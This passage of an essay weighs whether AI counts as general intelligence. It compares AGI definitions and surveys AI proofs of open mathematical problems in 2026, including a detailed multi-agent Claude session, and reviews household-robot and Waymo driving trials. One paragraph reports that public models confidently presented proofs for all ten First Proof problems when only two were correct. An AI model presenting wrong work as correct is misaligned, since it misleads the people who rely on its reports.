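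The team assesses such systems by breadth, depth, plasticity and continuity. Breadth is the range of physical conditions a system can handle. The team warns against measuring it by counting tasks, since differently named chores may need the same grasp, while a small change in friction can require a different one. Depth is how well and how reliably the system performs within that range. Plasticity is how few resources it needs to learn something new, counting any human demonstrations or adjustments. Continuity is how much of that learning lasts. Mathematical reasoning might help a system meet this definition, but no amount of it would be enough without reliable action.

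### One system under each rule

Suppose a system is perfect at mathematics, performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults in nearly all other desk work, and learns new desk skills readily, but can't do housework or any other physical work. Suppose also that it would earn 80% of the marks in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' nine categories other than mathematics.

| Definition | Weight of mathematics | Weight of physical tasks | Result |
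|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Almost none | Almost none | Nobody can compute it |
| Levels of AGI | One cognitive task among many | Adds generality, but optional | Expert AGI |
| Ten-category AGI score | 10%, up to calculus | None for motor skill | 82% |
| LAPITHS generality score | 12.5% | 50%, including the senses | 31% to 50% |
| OpenAI's charter | Its share of valuable work | Their share of valuable work | AGI, if it outperforms people at enough desk jobs |
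| Physical AGI | None set | Indispensable | Fails |

The 82% consists of 10 points for mathematics and 8 for each of the other nine categories. The LAPITHS score is a range because its scale allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, and "strong" could mean either 0.5 or 1. If quantitative reasoning scores 1 and the other three kinds score 0.5, the average is 0.625, and half of that is about 31%. The figures also include a zero for the whole sensory and motor part, which underrates a system that can see and hear.

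If the system were no better at mathematics than at other desk work, it would score 80% instead of 82% under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules, and no verdict in the table would change. If it could also do physical work as well as a capable adult, its LAPITHS score would rise by 50 percentage points and it might qualify as a physical AGI. So these definitions disagree about our example almost entirely because of physical tasks.

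The Riemann proof contributes little directly under any of the rules in the table. In an argument about AGI, it matters mainly for what it suggests about the system's other abilities, such as planning or learning, which the rules do count. Failed chores can count directly only under definitions that include physical tasks.

### When people still do the physical work

A system like the one in the example could also have odd economic effects. The economist Pascual Restrepo modelled a world in which AGI can do any human task given enough computing power. In his model, labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes the model's assumption that replacing human labour takes the same amount of computing in every kind of task.

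In Bara's version, the amount of a task that gets done is L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Bara makes α far larger for physical tasks than for cognitive ones. Total output is

Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

where A is productivity, C is cognitive work, P is physical work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much physical work matters. In a competitive economy with this formula, each kind of work earns a share of income equal to its exponent. Once machines do all the cognitive work and only people can do the physical work, labour's share settles at β. If β is 0.5, workers receive half of all income, however much computing power there is.

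That result requires a strong assumption, either that some essential physical task has an infinite α, so that no amount of computing can replace a person, or that the world's computing power stops growing before there is enough to automate physical work. Bara's own numerical example relies on neither. It gives cognitive and physical work equal importance, sets the computing needed to automate physical work at ten million times that for cognitive work, and lets computing power grow by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years, which cuts labour's share of income from 100% to 50%, and physical work after about 92 years, which cuts it to zero.

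An infinite α is hard to believe, since a human brain controls a pair of hands with a finite amount of computation. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might have the same effect. A limit on total computing power is more plausible, but then the conclusion depends on how high the limit is. The formula for output also fixes labour's share at β. With a more flexible formula, the share could rise towards 100% if cheap cognitive work were a poor substitute for physical work, or fall towards zero if it were a good one. The model also leaves out the price of the robots.

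Bara's economy still shows how much two meanings of AGI can differ. If some physical tasks were impossible to automate, the machines in it wouldn't be AGI in Restrepo's sense, because they couldn't do some human tasks. They could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and people would still earn half of all income.

### General relative to what

*The Relativity of AGI* contains a theorem that explains why such conflicts arise. The theorem takes a system's generality to be its average score over a family of tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. Suppose the system in the example scores 0.9 on desk tasks and 0 on chores. If a fraction w of the tasks are desk tasks and the rest are chores, its generality is 0.9w. With a pass mark of 0.6, the same system passes if at least two thirds of the tasks are desk tasks and fails otherwise.

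The general result holds because the pass mark for any system that does better on one task than on another can be set between its two scores. The system then passes if all the weight falls on the first task and fails if it all falls on the second. This applies to every system that isn't equally good at everything, and therefore to every person. According to the paper, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, their weights, the scoring method and the resources the system may use.

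Requiring a good score under every possible weighting doesn't solve the problem. Another theorem in the paper shows that the score a system can guarantee across all weightings is its score on its worst task, which is zero for the example system. People's guaranteed score would also be zero if the list included fitting shapes together in four dimensions.

The paper's proof doesn't establish its further conclusion that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can stop a system from counting as AGI. If the definition lets a system fail at 5% of tasks, the proof works by moving more than 5% of the weight onto a task the system fails. A tiny change is enough only if the system is already close to that limit.

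The Shanghai team, who care most about physical action, also say that generality is always relative to a stated scope, standard of performance and budget of resources. Some choices of weights are still better than others. It would be strange to claim that a machine can do whatever people can without considering any manual work, or to deny that it can reason based only on a list of chores. Claims about generality are also still true or false, even when they are limited to one kind of work, as in "It does most office work as well as a skilled adult."

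## What AI's proofs of open problems show about the systems that found them

A proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how the proof was found. The same text could come from one good idea or follow ten thousand failed attempts, and the idea could have come from the machine or from the person who prompted it. What the proofs of 2026 show about AI systems therefore depends on how people and machines did the work.

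### The record of 2026

De Toffoli and Duede recount that in May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The disproof came from OpenAI, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, an article about the next major result, in July.

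The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some function of the same kind undoes the original. Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5, posted a function of three numbers whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends several inputs to the same output, so no function can undo it. The function fits in one social media post, and other mathematicians could easily check it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem.

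In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It proved that a smooth flow acted on by a smooth outside force can break down in finite time, with some quantity becoming infinite. The proof is 166 pages long, and the model also checked it in Lean. Aaronson estimates that the computing cost $15 million or more. How much people contributed is disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's account of the part he and Alpöge played differs substantially from OpenAI's. Williams reports that the two announced a stronger result on 20 November.

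OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of them, special cases for another 27%, and a complete Lean proof for 42%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

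The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about colouring the dots of a network. Each line in the network imposes a rule, so that once you choose the colour at one end, only one colour at the other end will do. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. The conjecture says that telling networks where the best colouring obeys nearly all the rules from networks where it obeys hardly any is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Human researchers were working on it too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of an AI proof spread in September.

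The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17.4 million lines of Lean, followed on 20 November, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed it the next day. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in their minus signs. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the companies' proofs give different lower bounds, so the two systems reached somewhat different forms of the same theorem.

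Aaronson noted in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

### A two-day session with Claude

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do. In August Claude raised the proven minimum to 67.2%.

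According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the work began when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Some days later, Sumner told it to try again.

Claude then wrote Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, an account of the second session based on the logs. In that session, one instance of Claude acted as coordinator and did almost no mathematics. It wrote briefs for other instances, read their reports and decided what to try next. Each of the other instances saw only its brief and the files listed in it. In most research briefs, the coordinator also asked for arguments to be tested on a function for which the Riemann hypothesis fails, because any argument that "proved" the hypothesis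 for that function too had to be wrong.

The coordinator launched 60 agents. Thirty made unsuccessful attempts, 13 checked other agents' arguments, and 13 produced side results or background that others used. One reviewed the literature and one wrote the paper. Only two had the ideas the proof depends on.

The first of those ideas came from an agent's failed attempt to build a mathematical object whose existence would prove the hypothesis. A matrix in the construction needed to have no negative eigenvalues (numbers that summarise what a matrix does), but the agent found that it had many. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". It then suggested that the obstacle might be useful, since counting negative eigenvalues might limit how many zeros lie off the line, and gave the idea to an agent called E2. E2 found that a correctly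 built matrix had no negative eigenvalues in any of its tests, so counting them would achieve nothing. It counted the positive ones instead, which guaranteed that at least half of the zeros are on the line. This took E2 3 hours and 34 minutes, according to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a transcript of its run.

The coordinator responded "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent the argument to three more agents. It told them to find the error and forbade them to read one another's reports. They found one gap, and one of them proposed a repair. Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3". The coordinator briefed another agent and wrongly predicted which approach would work. The agent's experiments contradicted the premise of its brief, and it found a different inequality, with a five-line proof, that gave two thirds. A technical fault then stopped the agent mid-sentence. The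 coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line and restarted the agent.

A draft paper was ready about 38 hours after the session began. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, validated it, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it. Another staff member worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

Sumner contributed very little mathematics. Three of the first 13 lines of attack grew from Sumner's suggestions, and all three failed. The paper, whose named author is Claude, still credits Sumner with having "guided the investigation", which seems fair because Sumner kept it going. At the start, the coordinator reviewed 106 ideas left over from the first session and concluded that none was a partial proof. It told Sumner that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". It was right about the ideas, but it might well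 have stopped there if Sumner hadn't insisted. Three minutes before Sumner asked for two thirds, the coordinator had guessed that the request would come and judged the question sensible, but it hadn't started work on it.

Claude's account has the weaknesses of any participant's. For example, the coordinator credited a repair to the wrong agent during the work, and Claude later corrected this from the logs. The transcript of E2's run also omits its private reasoning, so readers can see that E2 reversed the idea but not why.

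A specialist contributed far more to the proof of the hypothesis itself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since student days. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting and then finding the harder setting where the same approach might work.

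Alpöge and Claude modeled their approach on Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves a counterpart of the hypothesis in a different number system. Stepanov's method uses a function that is zero many times over at the same points. Mathematicians test for such repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Using ideas from the simplified setting, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repetition with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum up to X, the chain should have √X links, which is a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

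The Riemann proof is the most famous result of the year, but Alpöge chose its direction. The August theorem, though less important to mathematics, is therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone, as are the October results that followed a single prompt.

### New ideas or large-scale search

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the text messages that Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, sent on the night of OpenAI's release. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of spreading out information so that a few spot checks will reveal errors, and researchers use codes to turn one hard problem into another. The new code was "some alien craziness" rather than either of the two that specialists would have expected.

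An expert who knows all the standard constructions is well placed to recognise a new one, so this is good evidence that the system did more than reuse a published method. But it was a first impression, formed when apparently nobody had understood the proof. Moshkovitz also found that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, included irrelevant citations, and did not explain why it could use earlier work that known impossibility results seemed to rule out.

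A strange solution doesn't by itself show insight. In 2006 NASA launched satellites with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. A program had designed it by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the versions that performed best. An engineer probably wouldn't have drawn that shape, but nobody credits the program with understanding radio waves.

Other October results vary in originality. One was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros beyond a certain distance from the critical line. According to the paper, its contribution was to make two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on its originality. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the hypothesis too. Combining known methods can evidently produce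 results that experts didn't expect. By contrast, Aaronson says that a faster way of multiplying matrices uses a completely different approach from earlier record-holding methods.

The system's results also contradicted expert opinion at times. Many of the year's results confirmed what specialists already believed, such as the conjecture about the limits of quantum computers discussed in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). But OpenAI's model also answered a question Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 about building quantum operations with the help of a classical look-up device, and the answer was the opposite of what most of their colleagues expected. A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have tried to prove the wrong statement.

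If the systems relied mainly on massive search, we would expect them to do best at finding counterexamples, because a search can stop as soon as one example works. The May and July results were disproofs of this kind, but only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples. The Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture are general statements, which no number of examples could prove.

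The proofs took a lot of search, as the 650 failed ideas and the $15 million show, but blind search could not have succeeded on any budget. If a proof requires 20 decisions with ten plausible options each, there are 10²⁰ possible routes, and a computer trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. The August session needed only a few dozen attempts, so something must have led Claude to the promising ones. The proofs don't show whether that was understanding or a trained instinct for what tends to work, like the one good chess players use when they reject most moves without being able to say why.

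### How many problems for each solution

Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance of solving any given open problem. If it attempts 4,000 problems, it will probably solve about four. An announcement of those four solutions would look the same as one from a system that attempted only four problems and solved them all. To tell the systems apart, we need to know how many problems each one attempted.

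For October, OpenAI did publish the number of problems it gave the model, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model produced publishable results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Full solutions made up 63% of those results, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems.

These rates are far too high for the successes to be flukes, but the model would most likely fail on a new problem of the same kind. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. If the failed problems took as long as the successful ones, each result required about 32 hours in total, which is still far less than the years a specialist might spend.

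Success rates also depend on who chooses the problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, perhaps for an easier set. Knowing which problems the model failed to solve would also help. If the failures were scattered at random, more computing might solve most of those problems, but if nearly all of them required a new theory, the model would have a specific weakness that its list of successes doesn't show.

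Mathematicians don't publish their success rates, and most would have a low one on problems like these, so it would be unfair to hold a 91% failure rate against the AI. But we don't need a human success rate to judge whether a mathematician is generally intelligent, because we already know a lot about what people can do.

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 avoided some of these difficulties by fixing the problems beforehand. Mathematicians supplied ten questions whose answers they had found but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. The Stack reports that the model may have solved five, but OpenAI's researchers had prompted it along the way and had not kept clear records, so the score doesn't measure the model alone.

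The organisers also tried publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable, these models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. Those models are old, and current ones do far better. But the test measured how well a system recognises its own errors, which a list of Lean-checked theorems can't show.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the suspicion that a company tried many problems and announced only the one its AI solved. In *The Riemann Hypothesis Has (Likely) Fallen?*, Bauschard (2026) recalls that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in May that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Six months later, Sutherland helped check the proof.

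### What a proof is worth and what its finder can do

As De Toffoli and Duede complain, the Riemann proof gives people no understanding. Ordinary proofs let a reader see for herself why a theorem is true, even though they are full of gaps and unstated assumptions and often contain small mistakes. A reader can't do that with seventeen million lines of Lean, so a mathematician who accepts the theorem has to trust the checking program and the people who ran it.

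The value of a discovery is often a poor guide to the discoverer's ability, so a valuable proof leaves open how intelligent the system that found it is. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because mould drifted into a dish of bacteria, and the discovery saved millions of lives without showing that he was a genius. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas but included hardly any proofs, so readers often couldn't see why the formulas were true, yet his ability is widely recognized.

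Whether the machine understands its own proof does bear on intelligence. People who understand a long argument can usually give a short version. According to Bauschard, Alpöge tried to generate a readable explanation of the Riemann proof, and the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Nearly all of the original was therefore unnecessary, so its length is poor evidence of how much planning the argument required. The length suggests that the prover could find a proof but didn't look for the shortest one, perhaps because Lean accepts a long proof as readily as a short one.

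There is some evidence on the other side. Moshkovitz asked the language model Astra to state clearly what one part of the Unique Games proof achieves, and Astra did so by combining claims scattered across the paper. That takes some grasp of how the argument fits together. But it doesn't show that the system that found the proof had the same grasp, because that system was a different, internal OpenAI model.

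### What proving leaves out

In an eight-page paper in 1859, Riemann showed that the zeros of the zeta function control the distribution of the primes, and remarked that they very probably all lie on one line. He tried briefly to prove this remark and gave up because he didn't need it for his purpose. His achievement was finding a question that has kept mathematicians busy for 167 years, rather than proving the answer. Solving open problems doesn't test the ability to find such questions.

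People chose the problem in nearly every 2026 result for which the choice is recorded. Frank (2026) makes this a central objection in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, arguing that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Frank, an astrophysicist, also compares mathematics to chess because both have formal rules that suit step-by-step machines. The comparison fits checking a proof much better than finding one, since the rules allow countless moves and don't indicate which ones lead to a proof.

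The objection about choosing problems is stronger, but the August session complicates it. Sumner asked for the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's coordinator came up with a narrower question that it could answer. This shows AI choosing its own questions on the way to a goal, but not whether AI can tell which goals are worth having. There is no agreed way to score that, and mathematicians often take decades to find out whether a question was a good one.

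The search for high-rank elliptic curves shows another limit. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate all the others. The last increase in the record by humans, from 28 to 29, took 18 years. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat that record within days, and Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* gives the ranks of its new curves as 30 and 31. By November, AI-assisted searches had reached 32. But these searches haven't settled the main question of whether ranks can be as high as we like, and finding a curve of rank 33 wouldn't settle it either.

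Some researchers think that building a new theory takes an ability that proofs don't require. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from assumptions, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain something. He argued in January that AI had mastered induction and was quickly mastering deduction, but had no mechanism for abduction. His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein had so little data that finding patterns in it could hardly have produced the theory.

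Zahavy may underrate what finding a proof involves. E2's reversal of its brief and Claude's suggested length for the chain of theta lifts both look like at least small leaps to a new hypothesis. But a mathematician can soon find out whether such a leap works by trying to complete the proof, while scientists may have to wait years for an experiment to test a new theory of nature.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test of this ability in February. In the version that Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes, researchers would train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could make a breakthrough like general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said.

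The test has three advantages. If its trainers were careful, the system could not have read the answer. No one would give it an exact statement to prove, so it would have to propose the principles as well as work out their consequences. Physicists could then score the result, because they know what the right theory predicts about the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight.

The cut-off date affects the difficulty of this test more than it seems to, though. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used it to predict that the sun bends light. In the 1850s, Riemann had developed the geometry that Einstein still needed. A system trained on this work would start about halfway to general relativity, and anyone who prompted it for a new theory of gravity would be telling it which problem was worth solving. The test would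 be much harder with a cut-off of 1904.

A failure would be hard to interpret. The system might fail because it had read too little, since far less text survives from before 1911 than language models now train on. Almost no physicist of the time could have passed either. Success would be far more informative, but Hassabis goes too far in calling it sufficient for AGI. He complains that current systems are inconsistent from one field to another, and a machine could rediscover relativity and still have that flaw.

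The 1911 test is also possible only because physicists already know the answer. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team, published an 83-page proposal for combining gravity with quantum mechanics, written with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat reports that it reproduces Einstein's equations in the appropriate limit and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. This is much closer to theory-building than any of the year's proofs, but physicists dispute the proposal, and they can't use Lean to check whether nature works that way. If it is right, it may be better evidence of Astra's intelligence than proving any theorem, but it could be decades before anyone knows whether it is.

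## What robots can do in homes and on roads, and whether the limit is body or control

A film of a robot folding a towel, like an announcement of four solved math problems, doesn't show how many attempts failed. It also doesn't show whether the robot could fold a different towel in another house. Rivière and Denain (2026) tried to answer both questions for 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI.

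For each task they picked whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, and left out robots that follow a script or that a person controls. They looked at how often the robot succeeded, how fast it worked, what it cost and whether it could cope with new places and objects. They then put the task in one of five classes, from "early research stage", where robots have managed only fragments of the task, up to "production deployment", where robots do it commercially to an acceptable standard.

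### Six chores in February 2026

None of the six household tasks had got past the middle category, "validated in lab". Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom had reached that category, partly because the company Physical Intelligence had shown its robots doing both in homes outside their training data. Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash were one category lower. For example, two robots had carried trash bags, but neither had lifted a bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut.

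Cooking was in the lowest class. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but people had peeled and cut the ingredients before the grilling demonstrations. No robot had used what it could already cook to learn a new recipe from a few examples.

The most reliable robots did the narrowest jobs. DYNA Robotics' machines had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, with 99% of the work judged acceptable, but the towels were similar. Warehouse robots picked up thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability, in buildings that people could arrange to suit them. Homes keep changing, and owners don't want to retrain a robot each time they buy something new, such as a duvet. Rivière and Denain therefore considered transfer to new objects and settings the main bottleneck, and advised readers not to assume a robot could do it unless the company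 had explicitly shown it.

They worried less about speed. Household robots were two to ten times slower than people, but a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work. Cooking is an exception, because food burns if the robot is too slow.

Parts of this picture are already out of date. In February, Figure's robot had tidied only one sofa area, with no sign that it could do the same elsewhere, and there was little evidence that robots could fold unfamiliar kinds of clothes. Figure and another company, Sunday, have since published much larger trials of both. But in October, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them.

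### The Robot Olympics

Companies usually choose the tasks they report on, which makes it hard to tell whether a robot is broadly capable or just good at those tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson had set. He had proposed 15 everyday challenges in five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The challenges included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan.

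Physical Intelligence took its latest general robot model, π0.6, and trained it further on each task. Most tasks required under nine hours of data, and the sock task required about eight. The robots won gold in three categories and silver in the other two. A medal showed that a robot could do the task, but not that it could do it reliably. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task.

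The company also gave the same training to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average. What π0.6 had learned from other robot tasks evidently made these new ones much easier to learn.

That is evidence of fairly efficient learning, which is what Chollet wants a test to measure. It is weaker evidence that the robots could cope with anything unfamiliar. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot with the key turned it to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock. They found no demonstration with any other lock, whereas a person who can open one front door can open nearly all of them.

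### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure tested transfer directly in a September 2026 trial. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its humanoid robots did three chores. Staff scattered toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped towels without controlling how they creased, and messed up the bedding. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean developers' account of Figure's write-up, the company compared two versions of its control model. Both had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but only one had first learned from Index, a huge collection of recordings of people's everyday behaviour.

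| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
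| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the version without Index, though the counts in its chart come to 8%.

Figure gave no credit for part of a chore and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. A living room with one toy left on the floor therefore scored the same as a room the robot hadn't touched. If the robot had the same chance with every toy, independently of the others, a 40% success rate with 14 toys means that it dealt with about 94% of them (0.94^14 ≈ 0.4). By the same calculation, the version without Index dealt with about 81%, so a moderate improvement with single toys produced eight times as many tidy rooms.

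The time limits were generous, at one minute for each toy and three for each towel. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of Figure's films. The limit allowed twelve. Figure also chose the homes and the chores. Rented rooms where staff have scattered toys may be easier to work in than rooms where a family has lived for ten years.

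Figure called the trial "zero-shot", which normally means without further training for the thing being tested, but here the term applied only to the homes and the objects. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training for the chores. The robot had practised all three chores (tidying, folding and making beds) elsewhere, and it used a separately trained version of its model for each one.

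腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* adds that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index. That could still be a lot of practice, because Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be nearly 1,000 hours. The trial is good evidence that the robot can do a practised chore in a new home, but not that it could do a chore it had never practised.

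Helix 2.5 also contains no language model. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text, but Helix 2.5 started from random numbers and learned only from Index before it was trained on the chores. Its 183 failures are therefore not evidence about what systems like Claude understand.

### A 99% success rate, and a 99.8% that isn't one

Sunday's robot, Memo, has two arms on a wheeled base. In July 2026 it completed 778 of 785 attempted folds (99.1%) in homes it had never seen, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). The nine types of clothing ranged from baby clothes to 8XL shirts. Some started inside out or in a heap on the floor, and when someone knocked a garment to the ground mid-fold, Memo picked it up and carried on. It used the same version of its model in every home, without further training there.

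Sunday measured all this itself, in homes it had selected. Its success rate isn't directly comparable with Figure's 62%, because Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels. If each towel was an independent attempt, 62% for four is about 89% for one. Memo, which doesn't have to balance on two legs, still did better, at 99.1% per garment. But at that rate, it would get through a basket of 30 without a failure only about three times in four (0.991^30 ≈ 0.76).

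In Sunday's other trial, of 121 folding sessions in 20 homes, the robot ran without remote control for 99.8% of the task time. This figure measures how much help the robot needed. It can be high even when the success rate is low, since a robot that folded every shirt badly without help would score 100%.

Short interventions also hardly affect the 99.8% figure. If each session lasted an hour, the remaining 0.2% would be about 14 and a half minutes over the whole trial, enough for 29 interventions of 30 seconds each. If these fell in different sessions, the robot would have needed a person in nearly a quarter of all sessions. The July figure is much more informative because it is a count of folds.

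### Driving

AI does far better at driving than at kitchen work. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Anyone who thinks AI can't yet handle the physical world has to explain this result or exclude driving from the physical tasks that matter.

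One explanation is that driving requires very little dexterity. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A car has to steer, accelerate and brake while avoiding contact with other objects. The rest of driving is mostly perception, prediction and judgement, which people are more inclined to call intelligence than gripping a towel. So if poor judgement were the main reason household robots fail, we might expect driverless cars to struggle too. The comparison is loose, because companies have worked on driverless cars for far longer and run them only in areas they have chosen.

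Driverless cars can still misjudge a situation badly. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides across the country but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

By Waymo's account these errors caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't have affected a crash figure like the 82%. That figure measures how safely the cars drive on average, which is what a passenger most needs to know. How the cars handled the closure is better evidence about general intelligence. A new driver who had never met a police roadblock would still understand that the officers wanted the traffic to stop. When human drivers enter closed roads, they are usually drunk, tired or distracted, and nobody concludes that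 they lack general intelligence. But several cars running the same software made this mistake, which suggests a gap in what the software can understand.

Nor was the car's body to blame. A person could have stopped the same vehicle at the closure with the same brakes.

### Putting a person in control

Engineers can try the same thing with a household robot by teleoperation, in which a person controls it from a distance. If the person can do the chore using the robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough, and its failures come from its control. Suppose a robot makes the bed in 56% of trials by itself and in 95% when a person operates it. Better control could then prevent most of the failures. If the person succeeded in only 60% of trials, better software would probably help very little until the hardware improved.

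When a person operating a robot fails at a task, the result is harder to interpret than a success. The operator may work through a headset with a slight delay, feel nothing the robot touches, and have little control of its fingers beyond opening and closing them. A good robot hand could therefore fail because of the connection between the person and the machine.

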